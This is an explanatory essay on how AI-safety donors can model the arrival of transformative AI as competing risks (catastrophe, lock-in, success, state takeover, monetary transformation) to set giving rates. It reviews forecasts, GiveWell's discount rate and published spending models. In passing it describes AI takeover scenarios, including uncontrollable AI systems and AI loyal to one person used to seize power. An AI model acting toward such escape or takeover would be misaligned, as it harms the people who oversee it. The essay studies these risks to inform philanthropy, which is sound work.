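# Splitting the arrival of transformative AI into separate risks for donors: catastrophe, lock-in, success, state takeover and the end of money's influence

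## Why donors would split one event into several

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm, and private donors pay for much of the nonprofit work in it. Donors who have set money aside for this must decide every year how much to give and how much to keep invested. Ruth, an invented donor, has a fund of $10 million. If she waits, the fund grows, and she may learn which projects deserve the money. If she waits too long, the money may no longer be of any use. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025), who normally gives 50% of his income, considers giving from his savings too, because employees of the AI company Anthropic might soon have billions to donate. The projects he most wants to support could then run short of capacity before they run short of money.

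Ruth worries most about the arrival of transformative AI, which could make her fund useless in several ways: humanity could go extinct, a dictatorship could become permanent, the problem she wants to solve could be solved, or the fund could lose its money. These outcomes have little else in common. AI could also transform the world while her fund continues to do good. Treating the arrival as a single deadline after which donations are pointless is convenient, because one forecast date then settles how fast to spend, but it lumps the first four outcomes together and leaves out the fifth.

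### Arrival, hazard and discount

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from a large grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version lists three ways to qualify:

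- AI can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI can do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons itself drives the transition.

People tend to picture far too small a change when they think of transformative AI. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than those from the Black Death and both world wars. These definitions of transformative AI leave open whether people come out of the transition better off, who is in charge afterwards, and what a dollar buys.

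Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters spread a probability over the coming years. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance in the year after. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 59% after five years and 35% after ten. A constant rate makes the calculation easy, but OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, calls it naive because forecasts at the time put more of the probability in later years than in the first few.

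The philanthropic discount rate is how much less a donor should value spending for each year it is delayed. At 4%, a grant that would do 100 units of good this year counts for 96 if it is made next year. Donors might discount because they care less about future people, but Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, gives four reasons that can apply even to donors who don't: all resources could become useless, the donor could lose access to them, the donor's values could drift, and the best opportunities could get better or worse. Very roughly, waiting is better when the fund's annual growth rate exceeds the discount rate.

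Donors usually include the arrival of AI in their discount rate as a single event. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, used a 4% discount rate in 2022, and OscarD notes that 1.4 percentage points of it accounted for major events that would radically change the world.

### Five outcomes and a residual

The probability that arrival leads to a given outcome, if arrival happens, is that outcome's share. The six shares below add up to 100%.

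| Outcome | What happens | What fails for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or suffers a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Nobody remains to help, or nobody whom help can reach |
| Lock-in | People survive, but values, institutions or rulers become too firmly fixed for later giving to change | The result is final |
| Success | AI becomes safe, or safety becomes so cheap or well funded that further donations add almost nothing | The problem no longer needs money |
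| State takeover | A government takes control of AI development or of private wealth | The donor loses the money, or loses access to the people who decide |
| Monetary transformation | Prices, ownership or money itself change beyond recognition | The donor keeps the money, but it no longer buys influence over outcomes |
| Residual | Transformative AI arrives and none of the five follows | Nothing: saved money still does good |

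Catastrophe covers cases where humanity as a whole loses its say, for instance to AI systems that nobody can control. If some people permanently rule all the others, that counts as lock-in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats AI takeover, the concentration of power and the locking-in of values as separate challenges. Under monetary transformation, Ruth might still own every share she ever bought, but in an economy where a central planner allocates everything and nobody sells her what she wants. Losing part of the fund in a market crash doesn't count. Dickens likewise includes only a complete loss in the discount rate, while a partial loss can go into the rate of return.

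Donors most easily forget the residual. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes two cases facing a biologist who has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate part of one's income. If superintelligence goes horribly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, hardly anyone will need help. Both cases are reasons to give quickly.

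The first reply described an intermediate case in which AI displaces almost all human labor, returns on capital may rise, and billions of people without savings need assistance that a donor with capital could pay for. A future that goes well for humans could also go badly for animals, and donors would then have many uses for the money they had saved.

People disagree sharply about how probable that middle ground is. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* pictures it as a tiny shoreline between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of limitless plenty, where a few oligarchs capture everything. Ruth needs a number as well as an image, because she would make different choices if the probability were 2% than if it were 40%.

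### What one number hides

Suppose Ruth compares notes with two other donors, Omar and Ines. All three put the hazard rate of arrival at 10% a year and have funds that earn 7% a year. They also assume, to keep the sums short, that whatever ends a fund's usefulness does so on the day of arrival. They disagree only about the shares (all figures invented):

| Share, given arrival | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
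|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Lock-in | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Success | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| State takeover | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Monetary transformation | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Residual | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the fund loses its use in the first year | 9% | 4% | 9% |

If Ruth keeps a dollar for a year, it grows to $1.07 but has only a 91% chance of still being useful, so its expected value is about 97 cents. For Omar, the expected value is about $1.03. After ten years, the dollar has grown to $1.97 and there is a 65% chance that AI has arrived. The chance that the money can still do any good is 41% for Ruth and 74% for Omar, so its expected value is 81 cents for Ruth and $1.45 for Omar. Ruth should therefore give now and Omar has a case for waiting, even though they agree about when AI will arrive.

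Ines is the harder case because her combined number is the same as Ruth's, but she still shouldn't copy Ruth. If giving away a whole fund today would remove one-thousandth of each donor's catastrophe share, Ruth's gift would lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points and Ines's by 0.01, a quarter of the benefit for the same money. Ines also loses less by waiting. In 45% of arrivals, the safety problem is solved and she still has her fund to spend on malaria or anything else that needs money, whereas in Ruth's most likely future nobody is left to receive it.

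Medical statisticians face this problem in hospital trials, where a patient may recover or die. A trial could measure the time until whichever happens first, but *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* rejects that combined measure as meaningless because it mixes an event that benefits the patient with one that harms them. "The year when safety donations stop mattering" has the same defect, since donations could stop mattering because of either success or catastrophe.

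The outcomes also differ in how much a donation made now can change their likelihood. Donors who fund safety research are directly trying to make catastrophe less likely and success more likely, and lobbying might affect what governments do with AI companies. It is much harder to name a grant that would keep money useful in an economy run by machines. A donor who mainly fears that money will lose its influence should probably still spend early, but on whatever does the most good today, since little can be done to prevent that outcome.

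The calculations above also assume that every outcome happens on the day transformative AI arrives, which is surely wrong for some of them. Extinction might follow within months, while institutions could take decades to become entrenched. If Ruth expected ten years between arrival and lock-in, she could hold some money back for those years, when she would know far more about who was about to entrench what.

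Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson take roughly this view in Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They don't see the arrival of human-level AI as a hard deadline, and they make a case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion, when AI workers could do the jobs that charities struggle to fill. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

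The replies show how much the case for saving depends on beliefs about what follows arrival. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from August 2026, MacAskill's draft has a large donor giving perhaps 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a funding platform, would make it 30–50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, in a passage that a reader posted under the same reply. He wrote that by the time the savings pay out, either everyone is dead, or humanity has already lost, or things are going well and funding is abundant. In the terms used here, those outcomes are catastrophe, probably lock-in, and success, with no residual. The reader who posted the passage traced the disagreement to MacAskill's view that the futures in which humanity survives still vary enormously in how good they are, which leaves a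 lot for money to influence.

Part of the disagreement is not about the shares. Manifund also expects other donors' AI investments to grow as fast as anyone's savings, so that each saved dollar becomes a smaller part of a much larger pot. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* makes a similar argument and adds that AI stocks do best in the worlds where transformative AI comes soon, which are the worlds where donors will most regret having waited. That undermines the steady 7% in the example. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal, stresses political timing, since money has to be given by about 2026, not in 2028, to shape what candidates run on in 2028. These are good reasons to give soon, perhaps better than anything in the table. But they would hold even if every arrival ended in the residual, so they belong in the ordinary part of the discount rate, and a donor who also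 includes them in the shares counts them twice.

### Futures with more than one ending

Several of the five outcomes can happen in one future, so counting that future under each of them could make the shares add up to more than 100%. Assigning each future to the first event that ends donors' influence prevents this. Cancer researchers use a similar rule. A tumor may return, spread and then kill the patient, but according to *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, competing-risks models usually count only the first of these events, because following the whole sequence rarely changes the conclusion. The reason is simpler for donors, whose savings can't achieve anything after the first event.

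In one possible future, a head of government uses AI systems loyal to one person to seize power, and within a month the new regime runs the AI companies and has frozen the accounts of private foundations. Eight years later it has automated its police and arranged its succession, and nobody will ever remove it. This future contains both a state takeover and a lock-in, but under the rule it counts once, as a state takeover dated to the first month. If the regime instead left foundations and their contacts alone but was impossible to dislodge from the start, the coup would count as lock-in. If the regime fell after three years and the foundations got their money back, donors' influence would only have been interrupted, and the future would be classified by whatever ended that influence later, or as part of the residual.

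Under this rule, the lock-in share can be lower than the chance of a permanent regime. Suppose a permanent regime emerges in ten futures out of a hundred, and in six of them it began by seizing the money. The chance of a permanent regime is then 10%, but the lock-in share is 4%. Anyone who enters a forecast of permanent dictatorship as the lock-in share will count those six futures twice. A donor who wants to know how bad the future might be, rather than how long a fund stays useful, needs the 10% figure.

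The event that matters to a donor can come before any visible disaster, and even before most people would say transformative AI has arrived. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to forecast is the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals and rival developers will soon release their own. It is already too late to prevent a takeover, though the takeover itself may be years away. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline gradually over several years. The point of no return must also depend on a donor's means, since someone who can finance a national campaign may still have options when someone who can pay only two researchers has none.

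Success is the best outcome on the list, but it counts as a risk to donors who save, in the narrow sense that it would end the need for safety donations and leave their fund without a use. A temporary glut of money doesn't count, because if donations exceed what good projects can use for only a few years, later donations may matter again.

Making AI safe also doesn't settle who benefits from it. One reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 essay about wealth after superintelligence, distinguishes AI that serves the moral good, and might redistribute all property, from AI that follows its company's specification. Suppose the second kind works as intended, and a decade later its owners use it to make their rule permanent. That future counts as success for Ruth's fund, which exists to pay for AI safety. A fund with a wider purpose could have spent the decade trying to prevent this, so its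 owner should count the same future as lock-in.

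## The arithmetic of competing events

Medical statisticians have a method for cases where only the first event counts. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016), a tutorial for heart researchers, defines a competing risk as an event that rules out the event of interest. In a study of deaths from heart attacks, for example, death from cancer is a competing risk because someone who dies of cancer can't later die of a heart attack.

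### The formulas

If h(t) is the hazard rate of arrival t years from now and pₖ is the share of outcome k, then the hazard of outcome k is h(t)·pₖ. Statisticians call this a cause-specific hazard, and it applies only while none of the events has happened. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) states that these hazards add up to the overall hazard. Here that requires the shares to add up to one, which they do only if the residual is included. A donor who leaves out the residual has to inflate the other five shares to make the total one.

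The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

and the cumulative incidence of outcome k, the probability that it has happened, and happened first, by time t, is

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) · h(u) · pₖ du

For each moment u, the formula multiplies the chance that AI hasn't yet arrived by the rate at which arrival at that moment leads to outcome k, and the integral adds up these products. If the share of arrivals that lead to outcome k is the same at every date, the result simplifies to Fₖ(t) = pₖ · (1 − S(t)), the share times the chance that AI has arrived. This holds even if the hazards change over time. A donor with fixed shares can therefore multiply each one by any forecaster's probability of arrival by 2036.

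### Ten years of Ruth's fund

Suppose Ruth now thinks catastrophe is less likely and holds the invented shares below, but still puts the arrival hazard at 10% a year. Applied continuously, that hazard gives a 9.5% chance of arrival in the first year and 63% over ten years. A flat 10% chance in each calendar year would give 65% over ten years.

| Outcome | Share | Hazard per year | Chance within ten years |
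|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 15% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Lock-in | 20% | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| Success | 15% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| State takeover | 5% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Monetary transformation | 10% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| All five | 65% | 6.5% | 41.1% |
| Residual | 35% | 3.5% | 22.1% |
| Arrival of any kind | 100% | 10.0% | 63.2% |

So there is a 41% chance that Ruth's fund has lost its use after ten years. Given the 59% chance that it hasn't, and 7% growth, a dollar saved for ten years has an expected value of $1.16. If she had treated arrival itself as the end of her influence, the figure would have been 72 cents, and she would have given the money away.

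The five outcomes have a combined hazard of 6.5% a year, but only until AI arrives. Treating that hazard as constant overstates the risk to Ruth's fund. Over ten years, it gives a chance of loss of 1 − exp(−0.65), or 48%, instead of 41%. By then, AI has arrived and left the fund intact in 22% of futures, and the constant hazard keeps exposing those futures to a 6.5% yearly risk from an arrival that has already happened. Over twenty years, it gives 73% instead of 56%. In the very long run, it makes the loss of the fund certain, although Ruth believes that 35% of arrivals leave it useful.

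Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) call the missing correction the reduction factor in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*. It is the proportion of cases that have had no event at all among those that have not had the event of interest. For Ruth, it falls from 100% to 62% after ten years (36.8% divided by 58.9%), which lowers the effective hazard from 6.5% to 4.1%.

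Ruth shouldn't use that 4.1% to make a decision in year ten, though, because by then she will know whether AI has arrived. If it hasn't, her hazard is still 6.5%. If it has and her fund survived, her hazard from arrival is zero. Putter and colleagues likewise say that the averaged rate is a poor tool for updating a patient's prognosis as time passes. The averaged rate suits a trust whose founder must fix the payout schedule today and can't revisit it.

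Doctors have made the mistake of using this shortcut on real data. Austin and colleagues estimated how many people hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario died of cardiovascular causes within five years. The usual survival curve, which treats a patient who dies of something else like one who has left the study, gave 43.0%. Cumulative incidence gave 36.8%. The higher number comes from the exponential of a single cause's accumulated hazard, which the course notes *Applied Survival Analysis* describe as "not a survival function of any kind."

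### Why separate answers don't add up

Now suppose Ruth asks five experts about one outcome each. Each expert shares her views exactly, but answers as if the other outcomes could not get in the way. They give her ten-year chances of 14% for catastrophe, 18% for lock-in, 14% for success, 5% for state takeover and 10% for monetary transformation. These add up to 61%, nearly half as much again as the true 41%, even though no expert has made a mistake. Cumulative incidences add up to exactly the chance that any of the events happens, but stand-alone estimates like these always add up to more, as Austin and colleagues note.

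The stand-alone answers also depend on the assumption that the outcomes are independent, which nobody can check. Each answer describes an imaginary world without the other outcomes, and Ruth needs the assumption to apply that answer to the real world. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption untestable and unjustifiable for cancer patients, since nobody can observe when a patient who died of a relapse would otherwise have died of the treatment. Ruth has even less evidence, because history will run only once, and the outcomes probably share causes. For example, a sudden jump in AI capability could make catastrophe more likely and also frighten a government into seizing the laboratories.

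Questions in real surveys can also cover different periods, such as when one asks about extinction by 2100 and another about dictatorship by 2050. It is cleaner to ask a single question, "If transformative AI arrives in 2032, which of these comes first?", and have respondents give six possible answers probabilities that add up to 100%. People who are better at forecasting dates can then estimate the probability of arrival.

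### Relaxing the assumptions

The shares can vary with the arrival date. If AI arrives next year, safety researchers will have had less time than if it arrives in 2036, so Ruth might put the catastrophe share at 20% for the first five years and 10% for the next five, with the residual rising from 30% to 40%. In the formula, pₖ becomes pₖ(u) and stays inside the integral. Her ten-year chance of catastrophe rises from 9.5% to 10.3%, because early arrivals are more probable than late ones, while her total rises only from 41% to 42%. The timing of the risk changes more. More than three-quarters of her catastrophe risk now falls in the first five years, which is a reason to prefer grants that produce results quickly.

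Delay after arrival matters more. *Reflection on modern methods* (Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno, 2021) describes a model with three states, healthy, ill and dead, in which a person can die directly or fall ill first. It applies the model to 34,491 older patients in the Valencia region who had left hospital after a hip fracture. A simple competing-risks model covers a patient only up to a second fracture. The three-state model gave almost identical results up to that point, and also showed that the risk of death was highest soon after the second fracture and then declined.

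For Ruth, the states are "AI hasn't arrived," "AI has arrived and the fund still works" and "the fund no longer works." If G(s) is the chance that the fund is still useful s years after arrival, the probability of being in the middle state at time t is

∫₀ᵗ S(u) · h(u) · G(t − u) du

Suppose lock-in follows the arrivals that lead to it after ten years on average, at a constant rate, while every other outcome still follows immediately. The chance of lock-in within ten years then drops from 12.6% to 5.3%, and the chance that Ruth's money is still useful rises from 59% to 66%. The additional 7 percentage points are futures in which lock-in is coming but a donor might still prevent it. Knowing only the share of arrivals that lead to lock-in isn't enough to identify these futures, because the share doesn't include when lock-in happens.

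If the risk after arrival were highest at the start, as it is after a second hip fracture, more of the loss would come early and donors would gain less by waiting. There are no data on this.

A state takeover that comes before transformative AI corresponds to the direct route from healthy to dead. The shares are conditional on arrival, so none of them can include it. It needs its own hazard, g(t), and the total rate at which Ruth leaves the first state becomes h(t) + g(t). If g is 1% a year, a takeover comes before arrival in 6.1% of ten-year futures. Another 3.0% have a takeover after arrival, so the chance of state takeover nearly triples, from 3.2% to 9.1%. The chance that the fund has lost its use rises by less, from 41% to 45%, because in some of those futures it would have lost its use anyway.

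### From forecast dates to hazards

Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If the annual hazard h is constant, then h = ln 2 ÷ (years until the median). Measured from mid-2026, a median of 2050 gives 0.693 ÷ 24, or about 3% a year.

That median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). But 3% is too high for this panel, because the experts' median of 2050 assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, which implies a constant hazard of 2.1% a year. Superforecasters also gave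 80%, but their median was 2047, which implies 2.4% a year.

The experts also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same condition, so the hazard can vary by period: roughly 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050, and 2.7% from 2050 to 2065. (These are approximations, because they multiply one median answer by another.)

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, imply a much higher hazard than the panel's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, puts a 35–65% chance on AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks arriving before 2028. That was less than fourteen months away, so the hazard is between 0.38 and 0.92 a year. A hazard is a rate and can exceed 1; these hazards correspond to a 32% and a 60% chance of arrival within the next twelve months.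 The hazards are about 18 and 43 times the panel's.

Different definitions of AGI don't explain the gap. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures Project's threshold requires at least as much ability. The panel question counts AGI only once more than half the panelists agree that it exists, but waiting for their agreement is unlikely to add twenty years.

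Timing explains some of it. The panel closed in May, while the AI Futures Project was reacting to an estimate that the evaluator METR made in the autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, then gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, a hazard of about 0.3 a year. By November all the authors thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, which implies a hazard above 0.6. The hazard therefore at least doubled in three months, largely because of a single estimate about one company.

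The track record favors faster forecasts than the panel's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The panel's forecasts also seem too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. A donor who uses 2% a year today is relying on the forecasters with the worse recent record. This doesn't confirm a hazard of 0.9, since accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are weak evidence about when AI will outdo experts at nearly everything.

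Ruth might reasonably split her confidence evenly between an annual hazard of 2% and one of 40%. To find the chance of arrival within ten years, she should average the probabilities that the two hazards imply, which gives 58%. Averaging the hazards into a constant 21% would give 88%, which is too high because each year without transformative AI is evidence for the slower forecast. After five such years her hazard would be down to 7%, and after ten to about 3%.

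Her total of 58% is close to the 63% in the worked example, so a constant 10% a year is an acceptable approximation over a decade. It is a poor one for the next two years, because it gives an 18% chance of arrival in that period, compared with 29% under the split.

### The GiveWell proposal

In 2022 OscarD proposed including a hazard of this kind in GiveWell's discount rate. Earlier discount rates had also included a yearly chance of disaster. In 2006 the Stern Review of climate economics allowed 0.1% a year for human extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023). GiveWell's allowance was larger, at 1.4 percentage points, and covered a broader range of risks. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) gave catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure as examples of these risks, and based the figure on the judgment of the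 researcher James Snowden.

OscarD started from two forecasts. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, then 18 years away, which works out to a 3.8% chance each year (solving (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5). A survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts had a median of 2059, or 1.9% a year, for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With some allowance for other upheavals, OscarD got a discount rate of 7% from the first forecast and 5% from the second. Charities that treat children for parasitic worms lose 45–46% of their estimated cost-effectiveness at 7% and 19% at 5%, because much of the benefit is higher income decades later.

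The proposal assumes the benefit ends whenever transformative AI arrives. The first commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that unless AI causes extinction, the poorest countries might not feel much of its effect for years, and that a life saved now could be worth more if AI makes lives longer or better. OscarD conceded that this weakened the conclusion. Another commenter, RobertM, doubted that the lag would be long enough to matter much.

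The shares let us roughly quantify the objection. GiveWell's donors have already spent their money by the time a treated child grows up, so neither a government seizing foundations' wealth nor lock-in by itself would take away the child's benefit. Catastrophe would, and monetary transformation might. These two make up 25% of arrivals on Ruth's invented shares, which cuts the 3.8% to about 1% a year. That is probably too low, because in some futures counted under success or the residual, everyone would be so rich that a slightly higher wage would hardly matter.

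GiveWell thanked OscarD for the entry and later commissioned the Rethink Priorities review, which recommended raising the total rate to 4.3% because of a higher estimate of economic growth. Rethink Priorities tentatively kept the 1.4% for upheaval, with low confidence, and noted that organizations linked to effective altruism used anything from 0.1% to 2.3% for existential risk. In a separate review, Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, proposed 2.3% for catastrophic risk. Joshi also took 0.1 percentage points off the overall rate because the rate is itself uncertain, which is the same effect as Ruth's falling hazard on a smaller scale. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (January 2026) also endorsed 4.3%, while stressing that the parameters are enormously uncertain.

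Whether 1.4% still makes sense depends almost entirely on which arrival forecast one believes. If 25% of arrivals wipe out the benefit, AI adds about 0.5% a year under the forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which fits comfortably within 1.4%. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, it adds at least 9%. Even at the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, 1.4% would be enough only if fewer than one arrival in 27 wiped out the benefit.

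## What existing giving models assume happens at arrival

GiveWell needed only a discount rate, because it was valuing benefits that other people would receive decades later. Ruth needs a schedule of how much to give from her own fund each year until AI arrives. Anyone who models such a schedule has to decide what a saved dollar is worth the day after arrival. Model builders have made very different choices, usually in a single line of their assumptions, and the choice strongly affects the result.

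### What leftover money is worth

Dickens's 2020 discount rate is the sum of yearly rates for extinction, expropriation, value drift and changing opportunities, and does not include arrival as an event. Extinction covers most of what this taxonomy calls catastrophe. Expropriation covers state takeovers in which donors lose their money, but not those in which they keep it and lose access to whoever controls AI. Value drift need not involve AI. Success and lock-in could enter only as worsening opportunities, and a yearly rate is an odd way to describe events that might take a month.

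A sum of steady rates also leaves no residual, since it makes the loss of the money certain in the long run. Dickens noticed this problem with extinction. At a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. So the risk is probably either much lower already or will fall after a dangerous period, and in both cases extinction hardly affects the long-run discount rate. If the arrival of AI is that dangerous period, a donor needs a model that treats the periods before and after it separately.

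Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, models a group of donors who start with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the donors have paid for enough research by then, the AGI is friendly. Otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research required is also unknown. After a friendly arrival the donors get utility equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital, and after extinction they get nothing.

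If the value of leftover money is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion is worth as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. The last few dollars are extremely valuable, so the donors always keep something back. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending schedule peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it starts at 5% a year and drops to 1–2% after the first decade if AGI still hasn't appeared. With a median a century away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

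In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value and simply minimized the chance of extinction. The best schedule then spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. Dickens dropped that version as too easy, since donors should obviously buy a lot of safety research if money can buy nothing else. Because both drafts come from the same person working on the same problem, comparing them is the nearest thing to a controlled test of how much the value of leftover money affects the spending rate.

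In the finished model, unfriendly AGI corresponds to catastrophe, and friendly AGI combines success with the residual. If AGI is friendly, the safety problem is over and donors can still use their capital for something else. The model omits lock-in, state takeover and monetary transformation. At the end of the essay, Dickens asks whether AGI might change the economy so radically that altruistic capital becomes useless, but the equations don't include that possibility.

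If Ruth adopted this model, she would overestimate how useful her savings will be after AI arrives. She puts the catastrophe share at 15%, so a two-way split would leave her money useful in 85% of arrivals. Her own shares for the separate outcomes put that figure at 35%, or 50% if she would be happy to fund malaria work once AI was safe. For that reason alone, she should probably spend faster than 3–5% a year.

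Another weakness of the scoring is that, if extinction counts as zero and survival counts as the logarithm of the remaining capital, the answer depends on the unit of money. For donors with $4 billion, counted in dollars, the logarithm is about 22, and spending half the money lowers it by 0.7. Spending that half is worthwhile under this scoring if it raises the chance of survival by slightly more than 3%, say from 80% to 83%. Counted in billions, the logarithm is 1.4, and spending half the money would have to double the chance of survival. Dickens acknowledges that the model is a toy and trusts it mainly for the direction of the effect, that shorter timelines mean faster spending. The 3% and 5% figures deserve less weight.

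### Models in which money expires

Economists such as Philip Trammell had already worked out spending schedules for a patient philanthropist, who has a low discount rate and so invests for a long time. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) thought this advice could be badly wrong for AI because it ignored when AGI might arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk, $4 billion in their main case, and calculate a probability from that money in six steps.

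1. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models that the funder can deploy. Influence means control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws.
2. Spending adds to a stock of each, with diminishing returns. The stocks can also decay: research goes stale when the field changes its methods, and influence over one company is worth less if a rival pulls ahead. Influence gets more expensive as more people compete for it.
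3. Unspent money grows, by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% after ten years. This includes new donors joining as well as investment returns.
4. The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is. The user of the model chooses how far one can stand in for the other.
5. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. A little preparation achieves almost nothing, the middle of the curve is steep, and further work near the top adds little.
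6. The model weights the chance of success at each date by the chance that AGI arrives then.

With p(t) as the probability density of arrival at time t, q(t) as the chance of success if AGI arrives then, and δ as a discount rate, the funder maximizes

∫ e^(−δt) · p(t) · q(t) dt

This formula has no term for money. Money counts only through the research and influence it has bought by the day of arrival, so whatever the funder still holds that day is worth nothing. The best spending schedule would be the same whether the residual was 5% of arrivals or 60%.

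The model lets users define success as avoiding existential catastrophe, aligning AGI with human values, or preventing suffering on an enormous scale. Depending on the definition, lock-in counts as either a failure or part of success. State takeover after arrival makes no difference in the model, because the funder has no further use for money by then.

An early takeover could be modelled through the discount rate, which covers catastrophes other than AGI and anything else that makes the earlier work useless. Cook and Corlouer try rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% a year, which imply a 5%, 18% and 39% chance that the work comes to nothing within ten years. The higher the rate, the more the funder should spend now. But the discount applies to research and influence as well as money, and a government that froze the foundations' accounts would not remove research that was already published. The risk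 of a freeze therefore belongs in the growth rate of the money, where it would strengthen the case for early spending further.

These are the rates that Cook and Corlouer found best for 2022 to 2030, as an average percentage of the funder's capital per year:

| How hard AGI is to get right | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
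| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders at the time were spending 1–3%. The bottom row has the widest spread because of the S-curve. When the problem is hard, a funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve if AGI is close, but does better to save until it has enough money to get there if there is time. The gain over simply spending 4% a year varies just as much, from 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median to under 2% with a hard problem and a 2050 median.

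Ruth can't find her own spending rate in this table by entering $10 million as the starting capital. In the model, a funder with a tenth of the money saves for longer because it has to move up the curve without other funders' money. Ruth's fund is a four-hundredth of a pool that other people are also spending, so her best rate depends on whether the pool as a whole is spending too slowly.

One feature of the model favors saving. Before AGI arrives there may be a fire alarm, a short period in which the funder knows that arrival is close and can spend heavily on last-minute work. If the funder can spend 10% of its money over six months after the alarm, the model's measure of success rises by 36% compared with no alarm. If it can spend 20% over a full year, the measure rises by 56%. Money saved for the alarm can therefore be very valuable, provided it is spent before AGI arrives. However, the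 alarm also raises the best spending rate in the years before it, which Cook and Corlouer describe as perhaps unexpected.

They also looked for cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it comes late. Such cases exist but are rare. In one example with a 2030 median for AGI, the problem is hard, the discount rate is only 0.5% and research can easily replace influence.

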